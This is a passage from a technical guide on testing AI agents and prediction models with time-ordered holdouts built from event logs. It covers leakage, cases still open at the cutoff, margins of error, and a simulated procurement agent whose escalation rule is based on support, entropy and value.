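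In a separate test of the markets, the researchers took harmless apps and malware from different markets, and the best detector scored 0.94. When they swapped the markets in the test set, it scored 0.08 because it had learned to recognize the market. A detector could make the same mistake in a time-ordered test, since splitting apps by date doesn't control for which market they came from.

Retraining may not solve decay either. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the original work, reports that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

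### Which candidate looks best

Companies often use a test to choose between candidates as well as to approve one, and the type of split can change the choice. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined this in *TabReD*, using eight industry datasets with tasks such as predicting loan defaults, insurance sales and delivery times. They made three time-ordered splits of each dataset and three random splits of the same sizes. They compared four models: XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), two neural networks, and TabR (which looks up similar training cases before predicting). They trained each model 15 times from different random starting points.

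The models' ranking and the gaps between their scores changed with the type of split. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks shrank in the time-ordered tests on six of the eight datasets. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may cope less well with change, or may have benefited from information that random splits leak across time. Scores generally varied more between runs in the time-ordered tests, so a single training run is a weaker basis for choosing a model there.

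TabR beat the simpler neural network on restaurant cooking times and insurance quotes under random splits. In the paper's main results, which use a single time-ordered split, TabR was slightly behind on both. On the insurance data, its AUC was 0.949 and the simpler network's was 0.950. A reversal this small would matter little to a company in itself, but the lead in the random test can mislead the company into paying for a more complicated system.

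Comparing random and time-ordered splits requires timestamps, which many public datasets lack. Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and judged that 53 could contain drift, but only 15 of these had timestamps. A company that keeps an event log already has them.

The best candidate can also depend on how long it will run. Pendlebury and colleagues compared DREBIN with a neural network over the two test years, using a measure they called area under time. For monthly scores f_1 to f_N, it is

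AUT = [(f_1 + f_2)/2 + (f_2 + f_3)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

Area under time (AUT) is an average of monthly scores in which the first and last months count half as much as the others. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give an AUT of 0.725. The neural network had the higher AUT over 24 months, 0.64 against 0.58, but DREBIN was better for the first few months. A company that planned to retest every quarter might reasonably prefer DREBIN, but a certificate that gave only the two-year average would not show this early advantage.

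### One cut is one draw

In the invoice example, moving the cut by one month raises the score from 60% to 95%. Chow and colleagues found differences of similar size in real data and called the effect temporal luck. They trained detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next. These are the results for DREBIN and another detector, MalScan, on one of the two malware collections, as F1 scores averaged over the test year:

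| Training year | Test year | DREBIN | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mean | | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.06 | 0.16 |

An evaluator with only the most recent cut would have chosen MalScan, which was far behind in the three earlier years. Results also depend on the collection, and on the other collection DREBIN's four scores stayed between 0.85 and 0.91. Chow and colleagues recommend repeating the test at successive cuts and reporting the mean and standard deviation, plus the individual results when the means are close.

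An average over cuts can mislead because it weights each past change by the share of tests it happened to affect. If the invoice company averaged its cuts after months 10 and 11, it would get 77.5%, as if every second month brought a new rule. If it instead made a cut after each of months 1 to 11 and tested the agent on the following month only, ten tests would give 95% and one would give 60%, for an average of 91.8%. That is close to the 91.5% in the calculation above because one change in eleven months happens to be close to a probability of 0.1. But the average still depends on a single change, and if finance had made it a year earlier or a few months later, all eleven tests would have given 95%.

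Käppel, Jablonski and Schönig (2021) point out in *Evaluating Predictive Business Process Monitoring Approaches on Small Event Logs* that when a process changes, a random split of its event log mixes versions of the process in both the training and test sets. A time-ordered split can instead leave one version entirely in the test set, as the cut after month 10 does. They still consider the time-ordered split closer to real use, since the model has to predict the future from the past.

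Whether a test on an unseen version is unfair depends on the claim in the certificate. If the claim is that the agent can apply the rule now in force, the 60% is irrelevant, because the agent deployed in month 13 will have learned from two months under that rule. If the claim covers a year in which more changes are likely, the 60% is the only figure in the example that shows how much a change would hurt performance. The company should report it and explain what changed. The next section covers how to choose the cut and what to do with cases still open on that date.

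### Choosing a model and testing it

The strongest recent argument against time-ordered splits concerns the validation set. Engineers usually set aside some of the cases available before the final test as a validation set and train on the rest. They use the validation set to compare versions of a model and to decide when to stop training. In TabReD, the validation set comes from the latest part of this earlier data, and the final test set is later still.

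Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, left TabReD's final test as it was and changed only how they chose the validation cases. When they chose them at random, the average result of eleven methods improved by 2.17%. They identified two reasons:

- A late validation set takes the most recent cases away from training. In an experiment with three methods, removing this delay improved results by 1.62% on average, and by 2.19% for a method that looks up similar past cases.
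- The final test set is further in time from the training data than the validation set is. Engineers therefore choose versions that suit a smaller change than the one ahead. Reducing this mismatch improved results by 0.59%.

Cai and Ye then designed their own split, which trains on the most recent cases and validates on the oldest. It improved results by 2.18%, about as much as random validation, but its scores were much more stable. Their standard deviation was 17% higher than with TabReD's original method, compared with 154% higher for random validation.

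Käppel and colleagues' results also suggest that recent cases are more useful for training than old ones. They trained a neural network to predict the next step in help-desk tickets and tested it on the latest 30% of the log. Trained on all the earlier tickets, it was right 74% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79% when they removed the oldest 90% of these tickets, but was 73% when they removed 90% at random. The older tickets seem to have lowered accuracy overall, and Käppel and colleagues thought changes in the process might explain why.

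For the invoice agent, suppose the company reserves month 12 as its temporal holdout. If the engineers validate on month 11, they have only months 1 to 10 for training, and the agent scores 60% on the final test. If they train on months 2 to 11 and validate on month 1, the agent scores 95%. But validating on month 1 is a poor way to choose between versions of the agent, because it favors those that follow the old rule most closely.

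Validating backward in time assumes that change looks similar in both directions. Cai and Ye found that this held for most of their tasks, but it didn't hold for the newspaper comments. Justen and colleagues divided these comments into five four-month periods and tested classifiers from each period on the others. The classifiers lost up to 0.31 in F1 on later comments but little or nothing on earlier ones, so validating only on earlier comments would have given almost no sign of the later losses.

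None of this supports a random final test. Cai and Ye measured all their gains on cases from a later period, and without that period they could not have known that random validation worked. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) retested systems that look for attacks in records of computer activity. They likewise reserved the final period for evaluation and used none of it to train a system, choose a version or set its alarm threshold. They did not require strict date order within the earlier data, because that could have left too few attacks for choosing a version or forced them to discard useful records of normal activity.

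The invoice agent escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold, which is its equivalent of the alarm level. If engineers adjust that threshold after seeing the results for month 12, month 12 becomes a validation set and the company no longer has a holdout.

After the final test, the company can also rebuild the agent on all twelve months so that its training includes the recent cases. The company then deploys a slightly different agent from the one it tested. This is usually sensible with a conventional statistical model and an unchanged training procedure, though the company should state on the certificate that the score belongs to the earlier version. It is harder to defend if engineers rewrite a language model's instructions by hand to cover the new cases, since nobody has tested the rewriting. The test cases may also have been in a language model's original training data, a problem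 covered in a later section.

### When random cross-validation works for time series

There is a class of forecasting problems in which random test cases are legitimate even though the data form a sequence. An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series from its own earlier values:

y_t = g(y_{t−1}, y_{t−2}, …, y_{t−p}) + ε_t

Here p is the number of earlier values and ε_t is the error, the part the model can't predict. A company might use such a model to forecast tomorrow's invoice count from the counts for the last seven days. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation* that ordinary cross-validation with random splits is valid for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated.

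The condition addresses the usual objection to random splits, which is that neighboring days resemble each other, so training on Monday and Wednesday may reveal something about Tuesday. An autoregressive model already uses the preceding days to predict Tuesday. If its errors are uncorrelated from one day to the next, the errors on Monday and Wednesday carry no information about the error on Tuesday, and the test is fair.

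*lassopack* (2019), which describes a statistics package, explains that a model can qualify even if it includes too many earlier values, but not if it is badly specified. Suppose the number of invoices each day depends on the numbers from the previous two days. A model that uses seven days can give the other five no weight, so its errors will be uncorrelated. A model that uses only one day will leave a pattern in its errors, and random splits may then give it too good a score. An analyst can check for this by testing whether successive errors are correlated.

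The R-bloggers post *Cross-validation for time series* (2016) states the rule more loosely. It allows cross-validation for any model whose predictors are earlier values of the series, which includes many machine-learning methods, but it omits the condition on the errors. An analyst who follows this version should still check that the errors meet that condition.

Splitting the data into random parts helps with short series, because every observation is used in turn for training and testing. The usual alternative is rolling-origin evaluation. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes it as moving observations step by step from the test period into the training set. This keeps events in order, but the earliest observations are never used for testing and the first models have little training data.

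Bergmeir and colleagues' result does not apply to the invoice agent, which decides from the supplier, the amount and the delivery record rather than from its own past decisions. The equation also has a single function g for the whole series, and a new approval rule in effect replaces that function partway through. Uncorrelated errors in months 1 to 10 would not help anyone predict the change in month 11. The company could use random parts to choose a model for the number of invoices it receives each day, as long as the pattern of arrivals stayed the same, but it would still need a temporal holdout for the agent that releases the payments.

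## Building a time-ordered test from an event log

A temporal holdout needs more than a cutoff date, because an event log also contains unfinished cases, wrong dates and fields filled in later. The procedure has six steps, each of which prevents a particular error.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Choose the date that orders the cases | Short cases crowd the test period |
| Set the cut | The test period is too small or unusual, or someone picked it for its good score |
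| Assign the cases open at the cut | The agent trains on events from the test period, or long cases disappear |
| Remove information not yet known at decision time | The agent sees hints of the answer |
| Leave a gap for late outcomes | The agent trains on outcomes nobody knew at the cut |
| Lock the holdout | Engineers fit the agent to the test cases |

### The date that orders the cases

A case has a start date, an end date and often several dates in between. Many companies export only finished cases, because an open case has no known outcome. If they then order the cases by start date, short cases are overrepresented at the end of the log, because longer cases that started at the same time are still open.

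In *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning*, Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) used data on 42,112 trials from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov to build a model that predicts, before a trial begins, whether it will have a high rate of dosing errors. They first planned to order the trials by start date and use the earliest 70% for training, the next 15% for validation and the latest 15% for testing. But their data included only trials that had ended, so a trial that began late in the period could appear only if it was short. Short trials also tend to enroll fewer people, so the validation and test sets had too many small trials. Ordering the trials by completion date instead made enrollment more similar across the three sets, but this comparison doesn't show how much the bias would have changed the model's score.

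The invoice company, which takes half a month on average to decide on an invoice, would have the same problem. If these times follow an exponential distribution, with many short waits and a few long ones, only 57% of the invoices received in month 12 have a decision by the end of that month. Those decisions took about a week on average. Slow invoices are probably harder, so a test on the quick ones would be easier than the agent's real work. All the invoices decided in month 12, including those received earlier, took the usual half a month on average.

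Ordering by completion date also has a drawback. Some trials in Hêche and colleagues' test set began before some of the training trials had ended, so in real use nobody could have learned from those training trials in time to make the prediction.

For an agent, the best date to order by is usually the one on which it has to act. In the sample log, a clerk lifted the payment block on invoice 0412 on 4 March, and a program cleared the invoice on 11 March. If the agent's task is to decide on the block, the date to use is 4 March. A cut on 8 March would put this decision in the training set if the company orders by decision date, but in the test set if it orders by completion date.

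Some invoices from month 12 will still have no decision when the company exports its log. *Creating Unbiased Public Benchmark Datasets with Data Leakage Prevention* (Weytjens and De Weerdt, 2021) deals with the bias toward short cases at the end of a log partly by removing long cases. If a company ignores cases that take more than six weeks, it can end the test period six weeks before the export, because every remaining case that began by then has had time to finish. This works better for comparing research methods than for a certificate. About 5% of the company's invoices take longer than six weeks, and nobody can tell which ones on arrival, so the company can't exclude them from the agent's operating boundary. Ending the test period early would also lose the six most recent weeks of evidence.

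### Where to put the cut

Researchers often reserve the last 20% or 30% of a log, but the size of that test set can depend on whether the percentage refers to time or cases. If a company's volume grows steadily from 500 to 1,500 cases a month over a year, the last 20% of the year contains 28% of the cases.

Wrong dates can cause larger errors. Weytjens and De Weerdt note that the first event in one purchasing log is dated 1948. If the real purchases in such a log took place in 2018, the first 80% of its time span would end around 2004, and the training set would contain only misdated events. The company should therefore check the earliest and latest dates before it calculates a cut.

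A fixed percentage also does not account for the company's calendar. If staff clear a backlog at the end of each month, a ten-day test period may miss it. The period should cover any regular cycle in the work at least once and include enough cases for a useful margin of error.

The company can use its change log to see which rules apply on each side of a proposed cut. It should decide, before it sees a score, whether the certificate will cover only rules the agent has learned or also rules the agent hasn't seen. If the company tries several cuts and reports the best result, the score will be too high.

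### Cases open at the cut

Long cases are open on more days than short ones, so the cases open on any given date are longer than average. About 500 invoices are open when the company makes its cut. Under the exponential assumption, they average a month from receipt to decision, twice the usual time. If the company drops them, it loses about 4% of its 12,000 cases but a much larger share of the slow ones.

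In *Survey and cross-benchmark comparison of remaining time prediction methods*, Verenich and colleagues (2018) tested prediction methods on 16 event logs, using the first 80% of cases by start date for training. They acknowledged that cases still running at the cut should be in neither set, but kept them in the training set because they didn't want to lose so many. A model can therefore learn from events that happened during the test period. In their log of traffic fines, the average case lasts 342 days, so the overlap may be long. They had also removed incomplete cases from the logs. Combined with ordering by start date, this can produce the bias found in the clinical-trial data.

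Stritzel, Hühnerbein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reproducibility in Predictive Process Mining*, consider it ideal to use only cases that start and end within the same period. This rule could remove much of the data when cases are long and the log is short, and they leave open what to do then.

A stricter method keeps the open cases but puts them in the test set. Ali, Dumas and Milani (2025), in *How Will My Business Process Unfold?*, set the cut where 80% of the log's time span has passed and train only on cases in which every activity has ended by then. For the test, they restore the log to its state at the cut by deleting activities that start later and blanking out the end times of those in progress. The model must then predict the rest of each open case from what staff would have known on that date.

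Ordering by completion date also puts these open cases in the test set, provided they finish before the log ends, but the two methods can score different steps. Suppose the cut is 8 March and the agent has to make every decision on invoice 0412. If the company orders by completion date and scores whole cases, it will score the agent on the 4 March decision to lift the block, which came before the cut. Under the strict split, the agent receives that decision as history, and the company scores only the later steps.

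The strict split leaves few long cases at the end of the training period, because only quick ones have finished. This is realistic, since a company that builds an agent today also lacks the outcomes of its open cases. If the agent learns from single decisions, the company can reduce the problem by training on decisions staff have already made in open cases.

### Information the agent could have had

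Even when every case is in the right set, the agent may receive information that nobody had when the decision was due. Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, measured the effect of such information on predictions of who would pass Open University courses, using 32,593 student records. With only the information available by day seven, their best model had an AUC of 0.715. When they deliberately included later records, the same kind of model reached 0.967. Adding only later coursework submissions and grades raised the AUC to 0.962.

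To prevent this, Lê and colleagues cut every source table at the decision time before they join tables or calculate totals. An analyst who first calculates each supplier's yearly number of disputes and then removes the later invoices still has the later disputes in the total. Lê and colleagues' software also checks the latest time stamp, T, among all the records used for each group of fields in a case. If t is the decision time, the program stops unless

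T ≤ t

The company has to apply this limit to each decision separately. If the cut is 1 December and the agent has to decide on an invoice on 9 December, it may use everything recorded up to the moment of decision, including events from December.

Time stamps won't reveal every problem, because many tables hold only the current value of a field. If finance blocks a supplier for fraud in month 12, a table exported afterwards may show the block next to an invoice from month 3. Lê and colleagues leave out fields whose availability they can't establish, unless they state an assumption. Their data had no release dates for grades, so they assumed each grade was known on the day the student submitted the work, which is probably too early for some grades.

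Future information can also enter the training data when analysts prepare the whole log before splitting it. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data used to detect attacks on industrial control systems, warns that analysts may rescale values using statistics from the whole dataset or calculate features over periods that cross the cut. Käppel and colleagues collected all activity names before splitting their logs so that their models could represent activities that appeared only in the test data. This helped them compare models fairly, but a company deploying an agent cannot list in advance all the activities it will later introduce.

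Lê and colleagues divided their students at random, so their test controls the information a model has about each student but doesn't show how the model would do with next year's students. An agent's test needs to control the information available at each decision and also separate earlier cases from later ones.

### Gaps for late outcomes

Sometimes the correct answer becomes known only after the decision. Suppose the invoice company counts a payment as correct only if nobody disputes it within two months. On the day of the cut, it doesn't yet know the outcome of payments from the previous two months, so it has to leave them out of training.

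*bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software for detecting data leakage, explains that a test that respects time order sometimes needs a gap between the training and test periods. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), which predicts surges in security alerts, removed all observations within 30 minutes of the cut between the two periods, so that no outcome period would cross the cut.

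A two-month gap leaves out much more of the data. By the end of month 12, the company knows outcomes only through month 10. If it tests on month 10, training has to end with month 7, because the company didn't know the outcomes for months 8 and 9 when month 10 began. The new approval limit took effect in month 11, so it appears in neither set. For recent months, the company would need a quicker measure, such as a reviewer's judgment of whether each decision followed the policy. It should report this measure separately, since a payment can follow the policy and still lead to a dispute.

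### Locking the holdout

Before anyone sees a result, the company should write down the cutoff date, the rules for including cases, the measure and the pass mark. It should then store the test cases where the engineers can't open them.

An agent can still be fitted to the test period even if nobody looks at the cases. Guerra and colleagues note that some methods for detecting attacks set their alarm threshold from the full range of scores in the test data. The invoice agent would have the same flaw if it escalated the 5% of each month's invoices it was least confident about, because on 3 December nobody knows which invoices those will be. The engineers need to set a fixed confidence threshold using earlier months and leave it unchanged during the test. If the company later uses the same holdout to approve another version, the cases are no longer unseen. The section on recertification addresses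 this problem.

### Identical partial cases on both sides

A clean cut can still leave the same sequence of steps in both the training and test sets, because organizations repeat their work. Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, examined this in five event logs often used to test models that predict a case's next step. They split each log at random five times and by start date once. In every log, more than 80% of the partial cases in the test set had the same steps in the same order as one in the training set, and in two logs the share was close to 100%. They also pointed out that Weytjens and De Weerdt's strict date split doesn't prevent such repeats.

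Abb and colleagues then built a simple predictor that gives the step that most often followed the same sequence in the training data. If the sequence is new, it uses only the latest step. This predictor did as well as a modern neural network on two logs and almost as well on the others. Neither could reach 100% accuracy, partly because cases with identical histories sometimes continue differently. Abb and colleagues concluded that these tests reveal little about how models handle unfamiliar cases, and that much of the field's apparent progress may be an illusion.

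Stritzel and colleagues, by contrast, regard repeated sequences as expected and valid. They are largely right for a certificate, because if most of next month's invoices will follow familiar paths, the test should contain familiar paths in the same proportion. Identical steps also don't always call for identical decisions. Invoices for €4,000 and €7,000 can have the same history, but under the new limit only the larger one needs a manager.

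Abb and colleagues' criticism still matters if the mix of cases changes. Suppose the agent gets 343 of 350 familiar test invoices right (98%) and 37 of 50 unfamiliar ones (74%), for an overall score of 95%. If the share of unfamiliar invoices doubles from 12.5% to 25%, its overall accuracy falls to 92%. The company can report accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar invoices separately and compare the agent with a simple lookup. If the lookup also scores 95%, the test gives little reason to pay for the agent.

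Repeats are more misleading when related items also share an outcome. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) studied 32.5 million lines from 120 software projects. Programmers often add lines together and later remove them together. When Gurov split the data by file between training and testing, a model that predicted removal had a concordance (the share of pairs ranked in the right order) of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. With stricter separation, the score was 0.61. Splitting by date helps because lines added in the same change have the same date and stay on the same side of the split.

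### How many cases to test

If the agent is right on a share p of n independent test cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

For 400 cases and 95% accuracy, this gives a margin of 2.1 percentage points, or an interval from 92.9% to 97.1%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate near 100%, gives 92.4% to 96.7%. A required accuracy of 97% would therefore fall inside the first interval but outside the second. A margin of one point would need about 1,825 cases.

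The margin is wider for smaller groups of cases. About 40 of the 400 invoices would be between €5,000 and €10,000, where the approval limit changed. Even if the agent got all 40 right, an error rate of up to about 7% in this group would still be plausible. The company may need to test extra invoices from this range and weight the results so that the range doesn't count too heavily in the overall score.

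The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Gurov found that nine of fifteen apparent effects on the survival of code were statistically significant only if he treated each line as independent. Invoices from one supplier can be related in a similar way. Suppose the 400 invoices come from 40 suppliers, with ten each, and errors on invoices from the same supplier have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then larger by a factor of

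1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The 400 invoices provide about as much information as 143 independent ones, so the margin of error grows from 2.1 to 3.6 points. Adding invoices from new suppliers would help more than adding more from the same suppliers.

### Moving the cut

These margins account only for the choice of cases within one test period, so the company also needs to repeat the test at successive cutoff dates, as Chow and colleagues recommend. Gurov used five cutoffs between July 2022 and July 2024, each time training on lines written before the cutoff and testing on lines from the next six months. Gurov reported the range of results as well as the average.

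Suppose the invoice company does this for months 8 to 12. Before each month, it rebuilds the agent by the same procedure from earlier cases, then tests it on 400 invoices from that month. Month 12 stays locked until the end. The results might be:

| Test month | Correct out of 400 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 382 | 95.5% |
| 9 | 378 | 94.5% |
| 10 | 384 | 96.0% |
| 11 | 340 | 85.0% |
| 12 | 380 | 95.0% |

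With a true accuracy of 95%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.1 points between months. The results for months 8, 9, 10 and 12 vary no more than that. Month 11 is about ten points lower, far more than chance would explain, and the change log shows that the approval limit fell that month. The standard deviation of all five results is 4.6 points, but nearly all of it comes from the drop in month 11, so it is not a good measure of ordinary monthly variation. Five results are also too few to measure that variation well. Even if monthly results were normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

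These tests evaluate the procedure for building the agent, because each month has a different version. This is a weakness if engineers write the agent's instructions by hand, because an engineer who recreates the month 10 version in month 12 already knows about the new limit and may prepare the agent for it without meaning to.

If an agent's accuracy normally varies from month to month, testing more cases from one month does little to improve a forecast. Suppose its true accuracy varies independently between months with a standard deviation of two points. If the company tests 400 invoices from one month and uses the score to forecast the next month's accuracy, the 95% margin is about 5.9 points. Testing 2,000 invoices from that month reduces the margin only to 5.6 points. Spreading the 2,000 invoices evenly over five months and averaging the scores reduces it to 4.4. None of these margins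 allows for another change like the one in month 11.

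## A procurement agent tested on later cases

Pal and Bhattacharya ran a complete test of this kind on the paint company's purchasing log, splitting it once by time. They built a simulated agent from the earlier 80% of the cases, ran it on the later 20%, and compared its results with predictions based on the earlier cases. The agent is simple enough that a reader can check each step in deriving its expected performance from past records.

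### The simulated agent

The agent is a table that records, for each situation in the earlier cases, which steps came next and how often. In a later case, the agent either takes the step that most often followed the same situation or escalates.

A situation, which Pal and Bhattacharya call a state, combines five facts: the latest activity, the type of item, whether the company must receive the goods before it enters the invoice, which of five value ranges applies, and whether a person or a program performed the latest activity. The last fact is uncertain for part of the log. In *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay*, an entry in a 2019 analysis competition, Porter, Masse and colleagues found no recorded user for 25% of events.

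If a state records only the latest activity, the log has 42 states and 498 combinations of a state and a next step. If it records all five facts, the log has 668 states and 3,262 combinations. The extra detail lets the agent treat cheap and expensive orders differently, but it leaves fewer past examples of each state.

### Decisions with little precedent

The support count N(s) is the number of times state s occurs in the records, and N(s, a) is the number of times step a came next. The estimated probability of that step is

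p(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

To measure how many decisions have little precedent, an analyst chooses a minimum number of examples, τ, and adds up the decisions that fall short of it:

B(τ) = [sum of N(s, a) over all combinations with N(s, a) < τ] / [total number of decisions]

Pal and Bhattacharya call this the state-action blind mass. In the full log with 668 states, it was 1.7% for a minimum of 50 examples, 4.6% for 200 and 12.5% for 1,000. When they counted examples of states alone, only 4.6% of events were in states with fewer than 1,000 examples. They conclude that a log can cover the situations in a process well and still contain few examples of particular decisions.

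A combination can fall short simply because the step is uncommon, so the 12.5% is less worrying than it sounds. If clerks changed the price in 500 of 10,000 visits to a state, the company has a good estimate that this happens 5% of the time, but all 500 decisions would still count as poorly supported at the highest minimum.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) defines blind-spot mass as the probability that a future case falls in a state with fewer than τ past examples. For τ = 1, which covers states that don't appear in the records at all, the paper uses the Good-Turing estimate. If f₁ states occur exactly once among n cases, the probability that the next case is in a new state is about f₁/n. For example, if 60 suppliers each appear exactly once among the invoice company's 12,000 invoices, the chance that the next invoice comes from a new supplier is about 60/12,000, or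 0.5%.

The estimate assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the company buys a firm with hundreds of foreign suppliers, the 0.5% no longer applies. Pal and colleagues present their measure as a complement to methods that detect change, since a stable process can also have many rare states.

Both papers calculate their reported figures from observed frequencies, so a state missing from the records gets zero weight. The purchasing figures also come from the whole log, so each later decision counts as one of its own precedents. To certify the agent, the company should count examples in the earlier cases and report the share of later decisions that have too few.

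### Entropy and the escalation rule

Even a state with thousands of examples can be hard to predict if many different steps follow it. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits:

H(s) = −Σ p(a | s) log₂ p(a | s)

The sum covers every step that has followed the state. Entropy is 0 if the same step always follows, 1 bit if two steps are equally common, and 2 bits if four are. Suppose a clerk has just recorded an invoice for a cheap standard item, and the earlier cases contain 80 visits to this state:

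| Next step | Times | Share | −log₂(share) | Share × −log₂(share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Invoice | 40 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Remove Payment Block | 20 | 0.250 | 2 | 0.500 |
| Record Goods Receipt | 10 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Change Price | 10 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Total | 80 | 1.000 | | 1.750 |

The entropy is 1.75 bits. If the agent acts, it will clear the invoice, and its expected accuracy against the log is 50%. Entropy doesn't determine this accuracy. If one step had followed 70% of the time and eight others had shared the rest equally, the entropy would be almost the same, 1.78 bits, but the expected accuracy would be 70%. A company that wants to limit errors could set its limit on the share of the most common next step instead of on entropy.

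Entropy is also misleading when there are few examples, because a state that occurs once has only one recorded next step and therefore an entropy of zero. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) compared prediction methods on seven event logs, including the purchasing log. Every method did badly on the log with the lowest entropy, 0.25 bits given a case's full history. Its 201,243 partial cases contained 168,344 different histories, so most histories had only one recorded continuation and looked perfectly predictable. The purchasing log had the highest entropy, at 0.75 bits.

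Pal and Bhattacharya's rule therefore requires enough examples as well as low entropy. It also takes account of the money at stake. If V(s) is the average value recorded in state s, the risk score is

w(s) = log(1 + V(s)) / [largest value of log(1 + V) in any state]

The agent escalates if any of these conditions holds:

- N(s) < 50
- H(s) > h, where h is the entropy limit
- w(s) > 0.6

In the example, 80 visits meet the support requirement. If the value is also low enough, the agent escalates when the entropy limit is 1.5 bits and clears the invoice when the limit is 2.0. It may clear the invoice with only 40 precedents for doing so, because the rule checks support for the state and not for the chosen step.

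The logarithm makes the money condition stricter than 0.6 might suggest. If the highest average value in any state were €1 million, the agent would escalate in states with an average above about €4,000. But the rule uses each state's average value, so it can't enforce a limit on individual invoices, such as the invoice company's €5,000.

### Results on the later cases

Pal and Bhattacharya report results at three entropy limits:

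| Measure | 1.5 bits | 2.0 bits | 2.25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted step accuracy | 72.1% | 67.5% | 65.4% |
| Realized step accuracy | 68.4% | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Predicted safe completion | 52.0% | 40.4% | 35.4% |
| Realized safe completion | 55.6% | 49.6% | 45.2% |
| Completion without human help | 3.3% | 16.1% | 23.1% |
| Human touches per case | 3.02 | 2.26 | 1.90 |

Step accuracy covers only the steps the agent chose itself. The prediction is based on how often the most common next step occurs in each state. Safe completion is the share of cases in which the agent chose no wrong step. Every escalated decision counts as correct, so an agent that escalated everything would score 100% on this measure. A case counts as completed without human help only if the agent never escalated and all its steps matched the log. Human touches are escalated decisions.

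The average later case has 6.53 events, so it has 5.53 next steps to choose. With the limit at 1.5 bits, the agent chose about 2.5 of these itself and got 0.8 wrong. At 2.25 bits, it chose about 3.6 and got 1.4 wrong. The looser limit avoided 1.12 escalations per case but added 0.60 errors, so the agent was wrong on more than half of the additional steps.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what people and errors cost. Pal and Bhattacharya give the expected handling cost of a case as

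C = c_A × T + (c_H − c_A) × E

Here T is the average number of decisions, E is the average number of escalations, and c_A and c_H are the costs of a decision by the agent and by a person. The paper also gives a version that adds a penalty for each error. If an agent's decision costs €0.10 and a person's costs €5, moving from 1.5 to 2.25 bits saves about €5.49 per case. That is worthwhile only if the average error costs less than about €9, and paying an invoice for goods that never arrived could cost far more.

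### From single steps to whole cases

At 2.0 bits, 42.3% of the later cases never triggered an escalation to a person. The agent matched the log at every step in some of these cases (16.1% of all later cases) and chose at least one wrong step in the rest (26.2%, or about 13,200 cases). A company would learn more about its exposure from the 26.2% figure than from the step accuracy of 63.7%.

One wrong step is enough to spoil a case, so the risk of failure grows with each step. If the agent had a 63.7% chance of being right at every step, independently of the others, it would get through 5.53 steps without an error only about 8% of the time. Among the cases with no escalation, it did so 38% of the time. Some of these cases may have been shorter than average, but successes also tend to occur together, because an order that follows the usual route is likely to keep following it, while an unusual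 order may cause several errors.

This also explains how the step predictions could be too high while the predictions for safe completion were too low. Pal and Bhattacharya predicted safe completion by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step, as if the steps were independent. Suppose an agent is right half the time on each of two steps. If its successes are independent, it gets both steps right in 25% of cases. If they always occur together, it gets both right in 50%.

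Escalations accumulate in a similar way, because one uncertain state is enough to bring in a person. Pal and Bhattacharya found 33 states that met the other two conditions and had an entropy between 1.5 and 2.0 bits. These states accounted for 13.4% of later decisions, but 69.1% of later cases passed through at least one of them. Most involved creating an order line, recording goods or recording an invoice, steps that most orders need. Raising the entropy limit to 2.0 bits let the agent act in all 33 states, and completion without help rose from 3.3% to 16.1%.

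Even these results assume that a mistake doesn't change what happens next. After a wrong step, the test returns the agent to the path that staff took, because the log doesn't show what would have followed the agent's choice. The next section discusses this problem.

De Smedt, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2026), in *DIFF-ERO*, warn that a model can predict single steps well and still allow sequences that don't belong to the process. They trained neural networks with an extra penalty when the predicted transitions between activities differed from those in the log. On this purchasing log, the penalty raised the F1 score from 0.72 to 0.79, while precision stayed at about 0.92. The improvement over ordinary training was not statistically significant across their six logs. They too scored only the next step, so their results don't show whether the penalty would help an agent finish whole cases correctly.

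### Possible causes of the shortfall

Realized step accuracy was 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9 points below the prediction at the three limits. The similarity of these gaps adds little evidence, because all three come from the same cases and largely the same steps. The gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in which cases were tested, even though cases from the same purchase order are related. According to *BPI Challenge 2019*, the log's cases belong to 76,349 purchase orders, so the later fifth contains roughly 15,000 orders. Even if each order counted as a single observation, the margin of error would be less than one point.

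The process changed during the period. Porter and colleagues found that an automated program took over one supplier's goods receipts from people in February 2018, and that a program began recording most of another supplier's invoices in August. From September, purchase requisitions (internal requests to buy something) became much more common, and several new users specialized in them. If cases finished at a steady rate, the cut fell late in the year, after all three changes. The agent's table would then mix old and new ways of working, while the later cases would mostly follow the new ones.

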